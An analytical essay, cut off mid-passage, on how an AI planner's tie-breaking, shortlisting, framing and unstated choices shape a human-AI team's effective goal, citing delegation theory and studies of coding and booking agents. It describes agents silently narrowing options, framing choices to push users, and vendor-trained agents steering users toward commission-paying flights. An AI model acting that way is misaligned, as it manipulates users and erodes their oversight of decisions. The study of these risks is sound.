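# Whose goals a human-AI team pursues when the AI does the planning

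## What does it mean to say that a human-AI team has a goal?

Here, a human-AI team is a person who sets an objective and an AI model that chooses how to reach it. Such teams book travel, buy goods and write software. The team's goal is often roughly what the person asked for, but a request usually leaves a lot open, and the model fills in the rest.

Suppose a woman has a meeting in Chicago on Thursday afternoon. She asks an AI agent (a program, built on a language model, that can search websites and make purchases by itself) for a flight that lands before noon. Eleven flights meet that requirement. The agent books a direct one that leaves at 6:10 a.m., on a large airline, for $310, although another of the eleven costs $190. She will get to Chicago in time, but the agent chose the early start, the airline and the price for her.

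The *stated objective* is what she told the agent to achieve, and the *planner* is the model that chose the means. Her objective is *underspecified*, meaning that several plans would satisfy it. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, a study of AI agents that book hotels, points out that in such cases the model, rather than the user, chooses among the options that satisfy the request. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes the same situation more formally, treating a specification as a set of conditions that allows some itineraries and rules out others, while the traveller's preferences stay hidden from the agent. Her specification allows eleven flights but does not rank them.

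A request can fall short of what a person wants in two ways, which call for different remedies. Sometimes she has a preference but hasn't mentioned it. In the travel tasks in *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well agents work with users, the simulated user might have a favourite airline but leave it out of the first message, and exactly one option in each pool meets every preference. A good question from the agent would reveal the missing preference. In other cases she has no preference because she has never thought about the choice, such as whether to leave at 6:10 or at 7:30, and if the agent asks, she may make up an answer on the spot.

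A request can also be more exact than the desire behind it. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagines a diner who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter how many. Language often forces people to declare desires more exact than the ones they have, and once they have declared them, they acquire an interest in getting exactly that. The woman said "before noon", though she might gladly have landed at 12:20 for half the fare. So one request can be too loose about price and too strict about time. A longer request helps, but few people give a booking agent as much detail as the flight prompt in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), which includes a $400 fare cap, a Friday departure after 3:30 p.m., a preference for direct flights, lowest price as a tie-breaker and a note that the airline doesn't matter.

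We can define the team's *effective goal* as the ranking of outcomes that best predicts what the team brings about across many situations. Let A be the set of flights that satisfy the stated objective on some occasion. If all goes well, we can predict from the stated objective only that the outcome will be in A. A ranking R lets us predict more if the team usually ends up with the highest-ranked flight in A, whichever flights A contains that day.

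We can learn little about a team's goal from a single booking. The 6:10 flight might rank first by earliness, by size of airline or by any number of other criteria. To tell these rankings apart, we need cases where they favor different flights, such as a day when the earliest flight belongs to a small airline. We also have to consider the human's choices. If the planner always proposes the earliest flight and the woman always refuses to leave before seven, then "the earliest flight after seven" predicts the team's bookings better than anything we could learn from either of them alone.

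### Who can still change the outcome

How much the woman can do to change the agent's choice depends on how they divide the work. In one arrangement, the agent gives her a *shortlist* of three of the eleven flights, and she makes the final choice among them. She can't choose any of the other eight unless she asks for more options or searches herself, and she may not know they exist.

In another arrangement, the agent proposes one plan and waits for the user's approval. She can refuse it, but her other options vary a lot between designs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. A "collaborator" can edit the agent's plan directly, while a "consultant" can only ask the agent to change it. An "approver" does even less, because the agent shows its plan for transparency without seeking comments, and stops only when it is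 stuck or needs approval for something consequential. In the paper's example, an agent at this level picks the format of a report, asks the user to confirm it, and offers alternatives only if the user refuses.

The agent may also plan and act alone. Feng and colleagues call the user of such an agent an "observer", who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The woman could use the off-switch to stop the booking, but not to get the 7:30 flight instead. She has most of her influence earlier, when she words the request.

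Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues, traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues add the claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. If that is right, better models do not by themselves push the woman out of the decision, because somebody chooses how much of it to leave her.

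However, the person with formal power over a team's plans can have little influence on its goal. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents that seek approval, since users who have stopped paying attention approve things less carefully. If a woman approves every flight the agent proposes, her veto has no effect on which flights the team chooses, and the team's effective goal is the same as if the agent acted alone.

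### Two ways of attributing a goal

*Goal attribution* means saying that a person, a model or a team has a certain goal. We might base it on the system's internal representations or its statements about itself, or on which goal best predicts its behaviour.

Dennett gave the second approach its best-known form, the *intentional stance*. You treat a system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, you might assume that a booking agent wants low fares and believes the prices on the screen, and predict that it will book the cheapest flight listed. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in volume really has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", in the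 words of the abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

This looks too generous, and Dennett himself raises the case of the lectern in his lecture room. We could credit it with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He answers that the lectern doesn't qualify because we learn nothing new from the stance. We already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit. The same requirement applies to teams. Anyone can look over a year of bookings and say that the team's goal was to book exactly those flights, but an effective goal has to help us predict bookings that nobody has seen yet.

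Another worry is that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. Dennett addresses it using Robert Nozick's thought experiment about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motion of particles, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them, but only someone who recognizes the movements as orders sees this pattern. He concedes that two rival interpretations may predict a system about equally well, and that no further fact then determines which is correct. He thinks this hardly ever matters in practice with human beings, because they are so complex and so richly connected to their surroundings. A team that only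 books flights gives interpreters much less behavior to go on, so such ties seem more likely there.

We can ask a person what their goal is, and Dennett counts a freely given answer as among the best evidence. With a model, researchers can also examine the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid, and then checked its moves against that picture. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one.

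This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Someone who watched only the moves might have concluded that the model wasn't heading for the goal square, when much of the time it seems to have been heading there using an imprecise internal map. However, simple interventions on the internal activity did not reliably change what the model did, so Arghal and colleagues have not shown that these maps cause the moves.

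The two approaches are less opposed than they look, since on Dennett's view an inner state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. But a team's goal is especially hard to identify from inner states, because there is no obvious place beyond the woman's mind and the model's network where the goal of the pair could be held. The effective goal is therefore defined in terms of prediction. What goes on inside each member matters again when we ask whose goal it is.

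### Why a tendency need not be a goal

A *planner's tendency* is a regular pattern in the plans a model picks. In a particular decision, it shows up as a *lean*, the option the planner favours. We can't safely infer that a model wants a certain sort of thing just because it keeps picking it.

Kireyev found that some of the weaker models consistently choose the hotel at one particular position in the list. Suppose a booking agent similarly always takes the first flight on the page. Its behaviour is regular, but if we shuffle the page, it takes whichever flight is now first, and no ranking of flights by price, comfort or airline will predict which one that is.

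The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test for whether an agent that books the first flight it finds has the goal of doing so. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many cues, and what these activities have in common is that they are all food-seeking. It isn't credible that a purely physiological account would reveal the same unity. A thermostat is different, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A planner with the goal of a low fare is like the animal. It might try a second website, shift the departure by a day, or look at flights into Milwaukee, and only that goal would explain what these actions have in common. The agent that takes the first result does one thing, and how it processes lists explains that completely, without reference to a goal.

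In one version of the grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal square, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in about two thirds of its runs and reached the goal square slightly less often than it did without a key there (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and applied that association to a task where it was irrelevant. That seems more plausible than the model having a goal of owning keys, though its moves alone wouldn't rule out such a goal.

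These tendencies can still do harm. Kireyev notes that whoever controls the order of the listings can exploit a model that consistently picks the listing in a particular position. If a booking site sorts flights by the commission it earns, the agent that takes the first result will book high-commission flights week after week, and a ranking by commission will predict the team's choices very well. The team's effective goal has then changed, even though the woman has never heard of the commissions and the model has no goal that concerns them.

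### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a debate about whether advanced AI systems will have goals at all. Much early writing on AI risk assumed that a superintelligent system would maximise some quantity over the long run. Rohin Shah argued in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that superintelligence does not imply this, because a program can select actions intelligently without searching for the ones that best serve a goal. Shah still thought goal-directed AI was likely by default for reasons of economic efficiency, because people have goals and will build systems that help to achieve them.

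In an earlier post of the series, Shah observed that the economic argument applies to the human and the AI taken together. People will pay for a combined system that reliably gets things done, but the AI need not have a goal of its own. For example, a human might decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI might plan no further than that evening. Shah added, however, that if the AI is much more intelligent than the human, it will probably be best to let the AI make most of the decisions, and then it may look mostly goal-directed after all.

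Other systems are hard to place on either side. In the discussion beneath *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah considers an AI that is uncertain what to aim at and learns it from a human. A goal drives its actions, but the goal comes from someone else. Shah calls this a "weird in-between place". A good booking agent would presumably be there too, because it should drop Chicago without resistance if the woman decides on Detroit instead.

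The combined system came up again three years later, in a debate over the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out that argument to look for holes in it, and listed economic value first among the reasons to expect goal-directed AI. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, defended the argument with a purely behavioural definition, on which a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective. If an AI only suggests plans for humans to carry out, they said, the humans and the AI together are the goal-directed system, and the argument applies to that system.

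One reader replied that such a system can carry out the human's goals only if the human can control the AI. Economic pressure may well produce teams that reliably achieve something, but without that control it may not be what the human wanted. The same reader was fairly hopeful that humans would have this control, since customers want power they can direct, and cars, for example, have become safer as well as faster.

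That hope is reasonable where customers can see the failure. An agent that sends people to Cleveland when they asked for Chicago will not last long on the market. But the market puts much less pressure on the agent's choice among the eleven flights that all get the woman to her meeting. She got what she asked for and probably never saw the $190 fare, so she has no reason to complain or switch to another agent. An underspecified objective therefore lets the planner shape the result without anyone noticing a fault.

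This raises the question of how far the planner's tendencies, and the way it selects and presents options, change the team's effective goal. It also raises the question of whose goal that then is. It could belong to the person who stated the objective, to the model that chose the means, or to the two of them together, as people sometimes say that a firm or a court has a goal.

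## How can choosing the means change the end?

The woman flying to Chicago left the choice among eleven suitable flights to her agent. A planner can shape the outcome by choosing among acceptable plans, by deciding which of them the human sees, or by describing them so that one looks better than the rest. Economists and political scientists developed much of the relevant theory for human delegates, such as managers, civil servants and expert advisers. Most of it also applies to AI planners, but parts of it assume that the delegate wants something, which may not be true of a model.

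### Breaking ties

In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ask how a government should tax people whose AI agents choose how much they work. In their model, an agent ranks possible actions by A = Û + b, where Û is its estimate of how good an action is for the user and b is any other consideration, such as a platform's interest in longer shifts.

Suppose a booking agent knows only what the woman told it. All eleven flights land before noon, so Û is the same for each of them and the choice depends only on b, the agent's own lean. An agent with a faint lean towards large airlines will then book one just as reliably as an agent with a strong lean. If the agent also knew that she cares about money, a saving of $120 would outweigh the faint lean.

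The agent can depart from what she would have chosen even when b is zero. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Û may be wrong, for instance because the agent mistakenly assumes she likes early starts. And if she is indifferent between flights, some procedure still has to pick one, even if it only takes the first on the page.

The same study includes 4,500 runs in which five AI models chose among work schedules. Each schedule listed its weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and an overall score. Models instructed to serve the user faithfully chose the highest-scoring schedule in essentially every run. When the researchers replaced the scores with a formula for the objective, the models' rankings agreed with the objective much less, and when they gave only the raw attributes, there was almost no agreement. Arithmetic errors explain some of this disagreement. But most real requests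 mention considerations such as hours, income and fatigue without saying how to weigh them, which leaves the weighing to the model.

### A shortlist from a hundred plans

A human who makes the final choice can apply her own taste to the options the planner shows her. How much this helps depends on how many options she sees, and we can calculate it exactly in a simple case.

Suppose 100 plans meet the stated objective. Each has two scores between 0 and 1, one from the human and one from the planner's ranking. All the scores are independent, and every value is equally likely. The planner shows the human the k plans with the highest planner scores. She judges them correctly and has to take one, so she takes the one she likes best. The planner's score needn't measure a benefit to anyone, because it only represents a plan's place in the ranking that predicts the planner's picks.

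Because the two rankings are independent, the k plans the planner shows are effectively a random sample by the human's ranking. She chooses the best of them, so her expected score is that of the best of k uniform scores, k/(k+1). She is equally likely to choose any of the k plans, so the planner's expected score is the mean of its top k. The jth highest of 100 uniform scores averages (101 − j)/101, so the mean over the top k is 1 − (k+1)/202.

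| Plans shown | Human's expected score | Planner's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The human's ranking is better served than the AI's once (k+1)² exceeds 202, which first happens at k = 14. This threshold grows with the square root of the number of plans. It is k = 4 for eleven flights and k = 44 for a thousand plans.

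We can also measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Narrowing 100 plans to one takes about 6.6 bits. A planner that shows the human three of those plans has supplied about 5.1 bits, and she supplies about 1.6 when she makes what looks like the decision.

If the shortlist were three random plans, the human's choice would still score 0.75 by her own taste, but only 0.50 by the planner's ranking. So she does no worse with the planner's three than with a random three. She loses out because she doesn't see the other 97 plans, which usually include the one she would have liked best. If the planner ranked plans by her taste instead, she would get 0.99 from a list of any length, even a list of one.

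Over many such decisions at k = 3, the planner's ranking predicts the team's choices much better than the human's does, so the effective goal is closer to the planner's tendency. But no fixed ranking predicts this team perfectly. Suppose the human's favourite plan is fourth in the planner's ranking, so she doesn't see it and takes the planner's first choice. The next day the third-ranked plan sells out, her favourite moves onto the list, and she chooses it over the plan she took the day before, although both were available on both days.

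### Relaxing the assumptions

In practice, the planner's ranking and the human's will usually agree in part. Suppose the planner ranks by the human's taste half the time and independently the rest. With three plans shown, her expected score rises from 0.75 under independence to 0.87. If the planner's ranking is the exact reverse of hers, she gets the best of her three worst plans, which scores 0.03. Independence therefore falls between these cases, and it is a fairly pessimistic assumption for a model that knows something about its user.

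The human may also misjudge the plans she sees. If she recognises the best of three plans only half the time and otherwise picks at random, her score drops to 0.63, while the planner's stays at 0.98 because every plan on the list already ranks high by the planner's standard. Longer lists may cause more mistakes. Someone who reliably recognises the best of three plans, but the best of twenty only half the time, scores 0.73 with the longer list and would score slightly higher with the shorter one.

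Finally, she might reject the whole list. Suppose she can do this once and must then choose from the planner's next three plans. She should reject the first list if its best plan scores below 0.75, which happens 42% of the time. This option raises her expected score to 0.83 and lowers the planner's only to 0.97. A right to reject helps her much less if the alternative to the list is bad, as we will see below.

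### Framing the options

A planner can affect a choice by how it describes the options, even if it leaves every option on the list. If the agent sorts the flights by arrival time, the woman sees that the 6:10 leaves the most time before the meeting. If it sorts them by price, she sees that the same flight costs $120 more than the cheapest. Both descriptions are true, but each draws her attention to one attribute. She gives that attribute more weight, so the flight seems better or worse to her.

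Suppose the planner shows 20 of the 100 plans, and its description adds 0.2 to the human's impression of the planner's top-ranked plan. The description raises her chance of choosing that plan from 5% to 25%. Yet the expected score of her choice, judged by her taste without the description's influence, falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. The description changes her choice only when the planner's favourite is within 0.2 of the plan she would otherwise pick. This happens about a fifth of the time, and she then gives up 0.1 on average.

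In general, a push of size d changes about a share d of the choices, but the human loses only about d²/2. She therefore has little reason to notice or resist small pushes, even though they change what the team does quite often. A later section covers the empirical question of how readily real users go along with a planner's pushes.

### Take it or leave it

Many agents offer a single plan for approval. The theory of such offers comes from the study of referendums. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied an "agenda setter", a body such as a school board that has the sole right to make proposals and wants the largest budget it can get. Voters can only approve its proposal or accept a fallback set by law. Political scientists had often assumed that competition between candidates would push public spending to the level the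 median voter prefers.

The setter can ask for more when the fallback is worse. Suppose a single voter would ideally spend $100 and minds overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the proposal leaves the budget at $60, she will approve as much as $140. If rejecting it leaves no budget, she will approve as much as $200.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will approve for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum so large that all of them would have preferred a cheaper bridge. In their model, voters can even be better off if the setter may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then doesn't mean going without the service.

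Suppose the planner in the 100-plan example is this setter. It now knows the human's scores and proposes the plan it ranks highest among those she would accept. If her fallback is worth 0.1 to her, she gets 0.55 on average and the planner gets 0.99. If it is worth 0.9, she gets 0.95 and the planner gets 0.90. Her veto is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from her fallback. A traveller who sees the agent's only proposal at midnight before the trip has a poor fallback.

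The limits of this power are less clear. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that control of the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but adds that nobody yet knew how broad those circumstances were. Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes a single vote with full turnout and a setter who knows the voters' preferences.

### Formal and real authority

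Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their model, an agent recommends a project to a principal, who can always overrule it. Each of them may or may not have learned what the projects are worth. If the principal has, she picks her favourite. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing for herself would risk picking a very bad project.

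Let E be the probability that the principal is informed and e the probability that the agent is. The principal gains B from her own favourite project and αB on average from the agent's, where α measures how well their interests agree. Her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, before subtracting the effort of finding out. Suppose she has the right to decide every booking but looks into only one in ten, while the agent is informed nine times in ten. Then the agent's choice prevails in 81% of bookings and hers in 10%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to propose anything.

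Some users approve plans because they have stopped paying attention, as the first section mentioned, but Aghion and Tirole show that approving without looking can also be sensible. In their model the marginal benefit of looking is (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and more trustworthy. With α at 0.7 and e at 0.9 it is 0.37B, and with α at 0.9 and e at 1 it is 0.1B. A better planner therefore gets less scrutiny and more often prevails when it and the human still disagree. The human may still be better off overall, but in those cases the effective goal moves towards the planner's tendency.

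Two of the other factors they identify apply directly to AI agents. A superior who oversees too many subordinates can't learn enough about any one project, so she approves many that don't suit her. Someone who runs twenty agents at once is in that position. Urgency has a similar effect, because taking time to check a proposal can mean losing the opportunity. A user shown a fare that expires in ten minutes will check it briefly at most.

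### Advice and discretion

So far the human could see what she was choosing, but often she also depends on the planner for the facts. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an expert who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different will divide the possible facts into ranges and report only which range the truth is in.

Suppose the right amount for the woman to spend on a hotel is equally likely to be any figure between $100 and $200. Only her adviser knows the right amount, and he always wants her to spend $10 more than that. If she trusted his exact figures, he would add $10. She would learn to subtract the $10, he would then add more, and so she can't trust any exact figure. She can trust him, though, to say "cheap" when the right amount is below $130 and "expensive" when it is above. She responds by spending $115 or $165, the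 middle of each range. When the right amount is exactly $130, he wants her to spend $140, which is halfway between the two, so he has no reason to mislead her. In Crawford and Sobel's model, advice gets more informative as the two parties' preferences become more similar. In this example, his advice becomes worthless once he wants her to overspend by $25 or more.

She could instead let him book the hotel. The economist Bengt Holmström founded the theory of this arrangement in the late 1970s. In his model, the principal can't pay the agent for good results but can decide which actions to permit, as Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. The agent then takes the permitted action that suits him best. Holmström mostly considered rules that permit a single interval of actions, and found that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should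 get more discretion. Later writers called this the "ally principle". The principle can fail when a single interval isn't the best rule, but Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that an interval is best when preferences are close enough.

In the hotel example, delegation works better than advice. With no advice, she would spend $150 and have a typical error (the root mean square) of $29. If the adviser tells her "cheap" or "expensive", the error falls to about $18. If she lets him choose, it is $10, and if she lets him choose but forbids him to spend more than $190, it is just over $9. At least while his bias is small, accepting it causes less error than losing information he has.

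Armstrong and Vickers study a version of the problem that is closer to booking a flight. Their agent picks from a limited number of projects, and the principal can check the one he picks but doesn't know what else was available. They show that she should sometimes forbid projects she would be glad to have. The woman might be willing to pay $310 if she had to, but capping the fare at $250 forces the agent to find the $190 flight. The drawback is that she doesn't fly on a day when every flight costs $310.

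A rule like that can be very effective. If the human with 100 plans announces that she will accept only a plan that scores at least 0.95 with her, and the planner proposes its favourite among those, her expected score is 0.97, compared with 0.75 when she chooses from three. No plan qualifies in only about 0.6% of cases. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) report in their survey of the field, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, that a threshold rule can secure the principal at least half of what she would get if she saw every option herself. The guarantee no longer holds if she has to rule actions in or out without being able to verify what a proposal is worth to her. A person who hasn't thought about departure times also can't set a threshold for them.

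### If the planner has no interests

The delegates in these theories pursue goals and adapt to the rules they face, and some recent work on AI makes the same assumption. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or hurt them, and asks how much information and discretion to give it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the human and the AI as maximisers of expected utility. It concludes that a human should delegate every kind of decision only to an AI with nearly the same values, but can reasonably delegate particular kinds to a moderately misaligned AI that knows more or can do more. The assumption doesn't fit a booking agent that always takes the first flight on the page, because that agent isn't trying to help, hurt or maximise anything.

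The shortlist arithmetic still applies to such an agent, because it requires only a ranking that predicts which plans the agent shows. Romer and Rosenthal's results hold only in part. The human still can't choose a plan she isn't offered, but a planner with a fixed tendency won't adjust its proposals to exploit a worse fallback or to win her consent. It can therefore leave her worse off than a self-interested planner would. In the 100-plan example with a fallback worth 0.5, she gets 0.75 on average from a self-interested planner that needs her consent and knows her taste, but 0.63 from one that just proposes its own favourite and lets her refuse.

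In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts in less effort, so she has a reason to leave him alone. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that gains nothing from getting its way. But she still has an incentive to check less as the AI improves, even if it wants nothing, because the parameter α can measure how well its proposals suit her.

Crawford and Sobel's adviser is vague because the person he advises would see through his exact figures. A model that habitually overshoots by $10 will still give exact figures, and anyone who knows this can subtract $10. Such a bias is easier to correct than a strategic one, but the user has to discover it first, which is hard from only a few bookings. Omission may be a bigger worry than lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another branch of the theory, in which advisers can withhold information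 but cannot lie. A traveller can check the fare on the screen fairly easily, so a booking agent probably influences the choice more through the flights it leaves out.

Limits on discretion work on any planner that obeys them, whether or not it has interests. Changing the delegate is harder. A firm can change a manager's pay or bonus scheme, but Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a firm using a commercial model can't change the values the vendor trained into it. Park gave several models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is within legal limits but rising, and then added pressure from shareholders, rivals or a looming bankruptcy. In cases where Meta's Llama 3.1 8B first recommended the cautious option, the pressure reversed its recommendation 67% of the time before instruction training and 9% of the time after it. The rate was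 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, both commercial models.

Training also changed whose interests the models put first. When Park asked the Llama models to rank five groups in typical company decisions, the untrained versions put shareholders first 69% of the time and the trained versions 28%, while the figure for customers rose from 8% to 42%. Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. The evidence for that is weaker, because the added pressure was brief and general, and a firm that spelled out its policy might have shifted the models further. Firms may also welcome a model that won't compromise on food safety. But the trained models' tendency to rank customers above shareholders came from training rather than from the firm or its request.

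Even if the model has no interests of its own, its vendor does. If a travel company trains its agent to favour flights that pay a commission, and records which proposals customers refuse, it can learn how bad an offer they will still accept. This puts the company in much the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter.

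## Which decisions does the AI make, and what tendencies does it bring to them?

Theory shows how a planner's tendencies can change what a team does. The size of this effect in practice depends on how many decisions people leave to AI models and which choices the models tend to favor. Some of the best data on the number of decisions come from programming, because a session with a coding agent leaves a written record of every instruction and action.

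### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. In each, the user writes a prompt and Claude takes around ten actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command.

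Anthropic had an AI model read the transcripts, list the meaningful decisions in each session, and credit each one to the user or to Claude. The model separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

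Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That is roughly right, but Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions, and planning includes deciding what counts as done. If a shop owner asks for a faster website and the agent stops once pages load in two seconds, the agent has chosen the target as well as the method.

The main weakness of this measure is that it counts decisions without weighing their consequences. Suppose a user makes nine planning decisions about the colours and layout of a booking site, and Claude makes one, requiring customers to open an account before booking. The user's share is 90%, but Claude's decision may matter more to the business than the other nine together. The measure counts the choice of programming language as execution, although that choice can constrain a company for years. The shares also depend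 on how finely the classifier divides the work, since "add a login page" could be one decision or six.

The attributions are also hard to check. Claude Code automatically records whether a session changed any code, so Anthropic could test some of its other labels against that record, but it has no similar record of who made each decision. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions, and adds that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. Still, one result suggests that the attributions reflect real differences between sessions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

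Users can keep their influence even when the AI takes a long chain of actions. Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices and twelve for experts. Anthropic's examples of experts include an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Claude may do far more work for her than for a novice and still have less influence over the result.

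*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that developers describe a similar division of labour. Early adopters in 2025 saw themselves as fully accountable. They worked out the requirements, set the terms of the design and judged the results, while the agent played a supporting role but perhaps did more of the work. By 2026 the split was much the same, but many developers said the agent played a larger part in the steps they had kept for themselves.

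However, people can report only the decisions they notice. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) warns that developers often don't realise that an agent is making important design decisions without them. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded how people talk during "vibe coding", in which they describe the software they want and let an AI write it. They named themselves as the creator about two thirds of the time when narrating the work, but credited the AI about two thirds of the time when saying who had made the product. They seem to have known that much of the product wasn't theirs, but knowing this in general doesn't tell anyone which design decisions to check.

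### Where the requirements come from

Another way to measure the AI's part is to track who introduced each piece of the goal. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called CoTrace, which represents a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements that can be checked separately. In the paper's example, the outcome is a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement is a rest stop after lunch. For the woman flying to Chicago, the outcome is a booked flight, and her one requirement is that it lands before noon. If the agent replies that it will look only at direct flights, it has added a requirement of its own.

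CoTrace uses AI models to break a conversation into small actions, such as asking a question, setting a constraint or supplying code, and to label each as shaping the goal or carrying it out. It then extracts the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one. It also scores how strongly earlier actions influenced each requirement. A person's contribution to a requirement is the sum of their actions' scores, with separate totals for shaping the goal and carrying it out.

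The AI's influence can be indirect. For example, a user might ask for no more than three museums after seeing the AI's draft itinerary with six. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had stated themselves and found that 60% were prompted by something the AI had produced. They also checked samples of CoTrace's output by hand and found it more than 90% accurate.

They applied the tool to 638 publicly available conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11% to 26% of the goal shaping, depending on the kind of task, and nearly all of the execution. They had the most influence on individual requirements, less on subgoals, and rarely influenced the overall outcome. By the later stages of data analysis conversations, the models were introducing more requirements than the users were. In technical work, many of the models' additions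 were constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness, including some kinds that users rarely specified.

As in the Claude Code data, people set the direction and models fill in the detail. But detail can decide the outcome. Adding "direct flights only" could determine which of the eleven flights to Chicago the woman takes.

### Choices that nobody states

Kim and colleagues also studied people working with agents that can use tools on their own. The models introduced a much smaller share of the requirements there than in the chatbot conversations. Their share was 5% against 33% in academic writing, 6% against 47% in data analysis, and 18% against 38% in planning. Kim and colleagues infer that agents take less initiative in shaping goals.

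There is reason to doubt this, because CoTrace traces requirements through what the two parties say to each other. The tool can find the requirement when a chatbot writes "I'll assume you want a direct flight". An agent that ticks the "direct only" box on a travel site and books the first result has applied the same requirement without stating it. In a simulation, the share of requirements to which agents contributed directly rose from 25% to 43% when they had to send a message before each action. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents explaining their plans "rather than acting silently". So at least part of the gap between chatbots and agents may come from how much they say. This may not explain the whole gap, since having to write a plan could also lead a model to think of new requirements. The two sets of real conversations also differ in their users and models.

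Users don't seem to have a clear picture of the AI's part either. Kim and colleagues had ten frequent users of AI plan one trip with an AI model and another with a human partner. The participants rated their own contribution and the AI's on a five-point scale, looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and rated them again. On average, their rating of their own part in carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points, and their rating of the AI's part rose by 0.5. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new. One was surprised by how much the AI had decided without being told, and another said they agreed with the results but hadn't made the "micro decisions".

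Participants changed their rating of how far the AI shaped their goals by 1.6 points on average, but some raised it and others lowered it, and the average rating fell by 0.4. This suggests that people are unsure who shaped the goal, but it doesn't show that they tend to underestimate or overestimate the AI's influence. The study is also very small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen.

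Influence was harder to spot with an AI partner than with a human one. With an AI partner, about 25% of the remarks that influenced the plan did so indirectly, compared with 15% with a human partner. Human partners more often acknowledged a suggestion and settled the matter within a few turns.

### The same request from rich and poor users

To find out which way a model leans, which these shares don't measure, researchers keep the request the same, change one thing in its context, and see whether the model's choice changes. This also reveals choices that nobody stated.

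In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) varied the user's wealth. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who were either wealthy or short of money and also differed in job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each combination of these five attributes occurred once, so the rich and poor groups were alike in everything else. For each Alex, 13 models searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. They did the same for health insurance plans and PhD programmes. The models could look up Alex's profile, but the request didn't ask them to.

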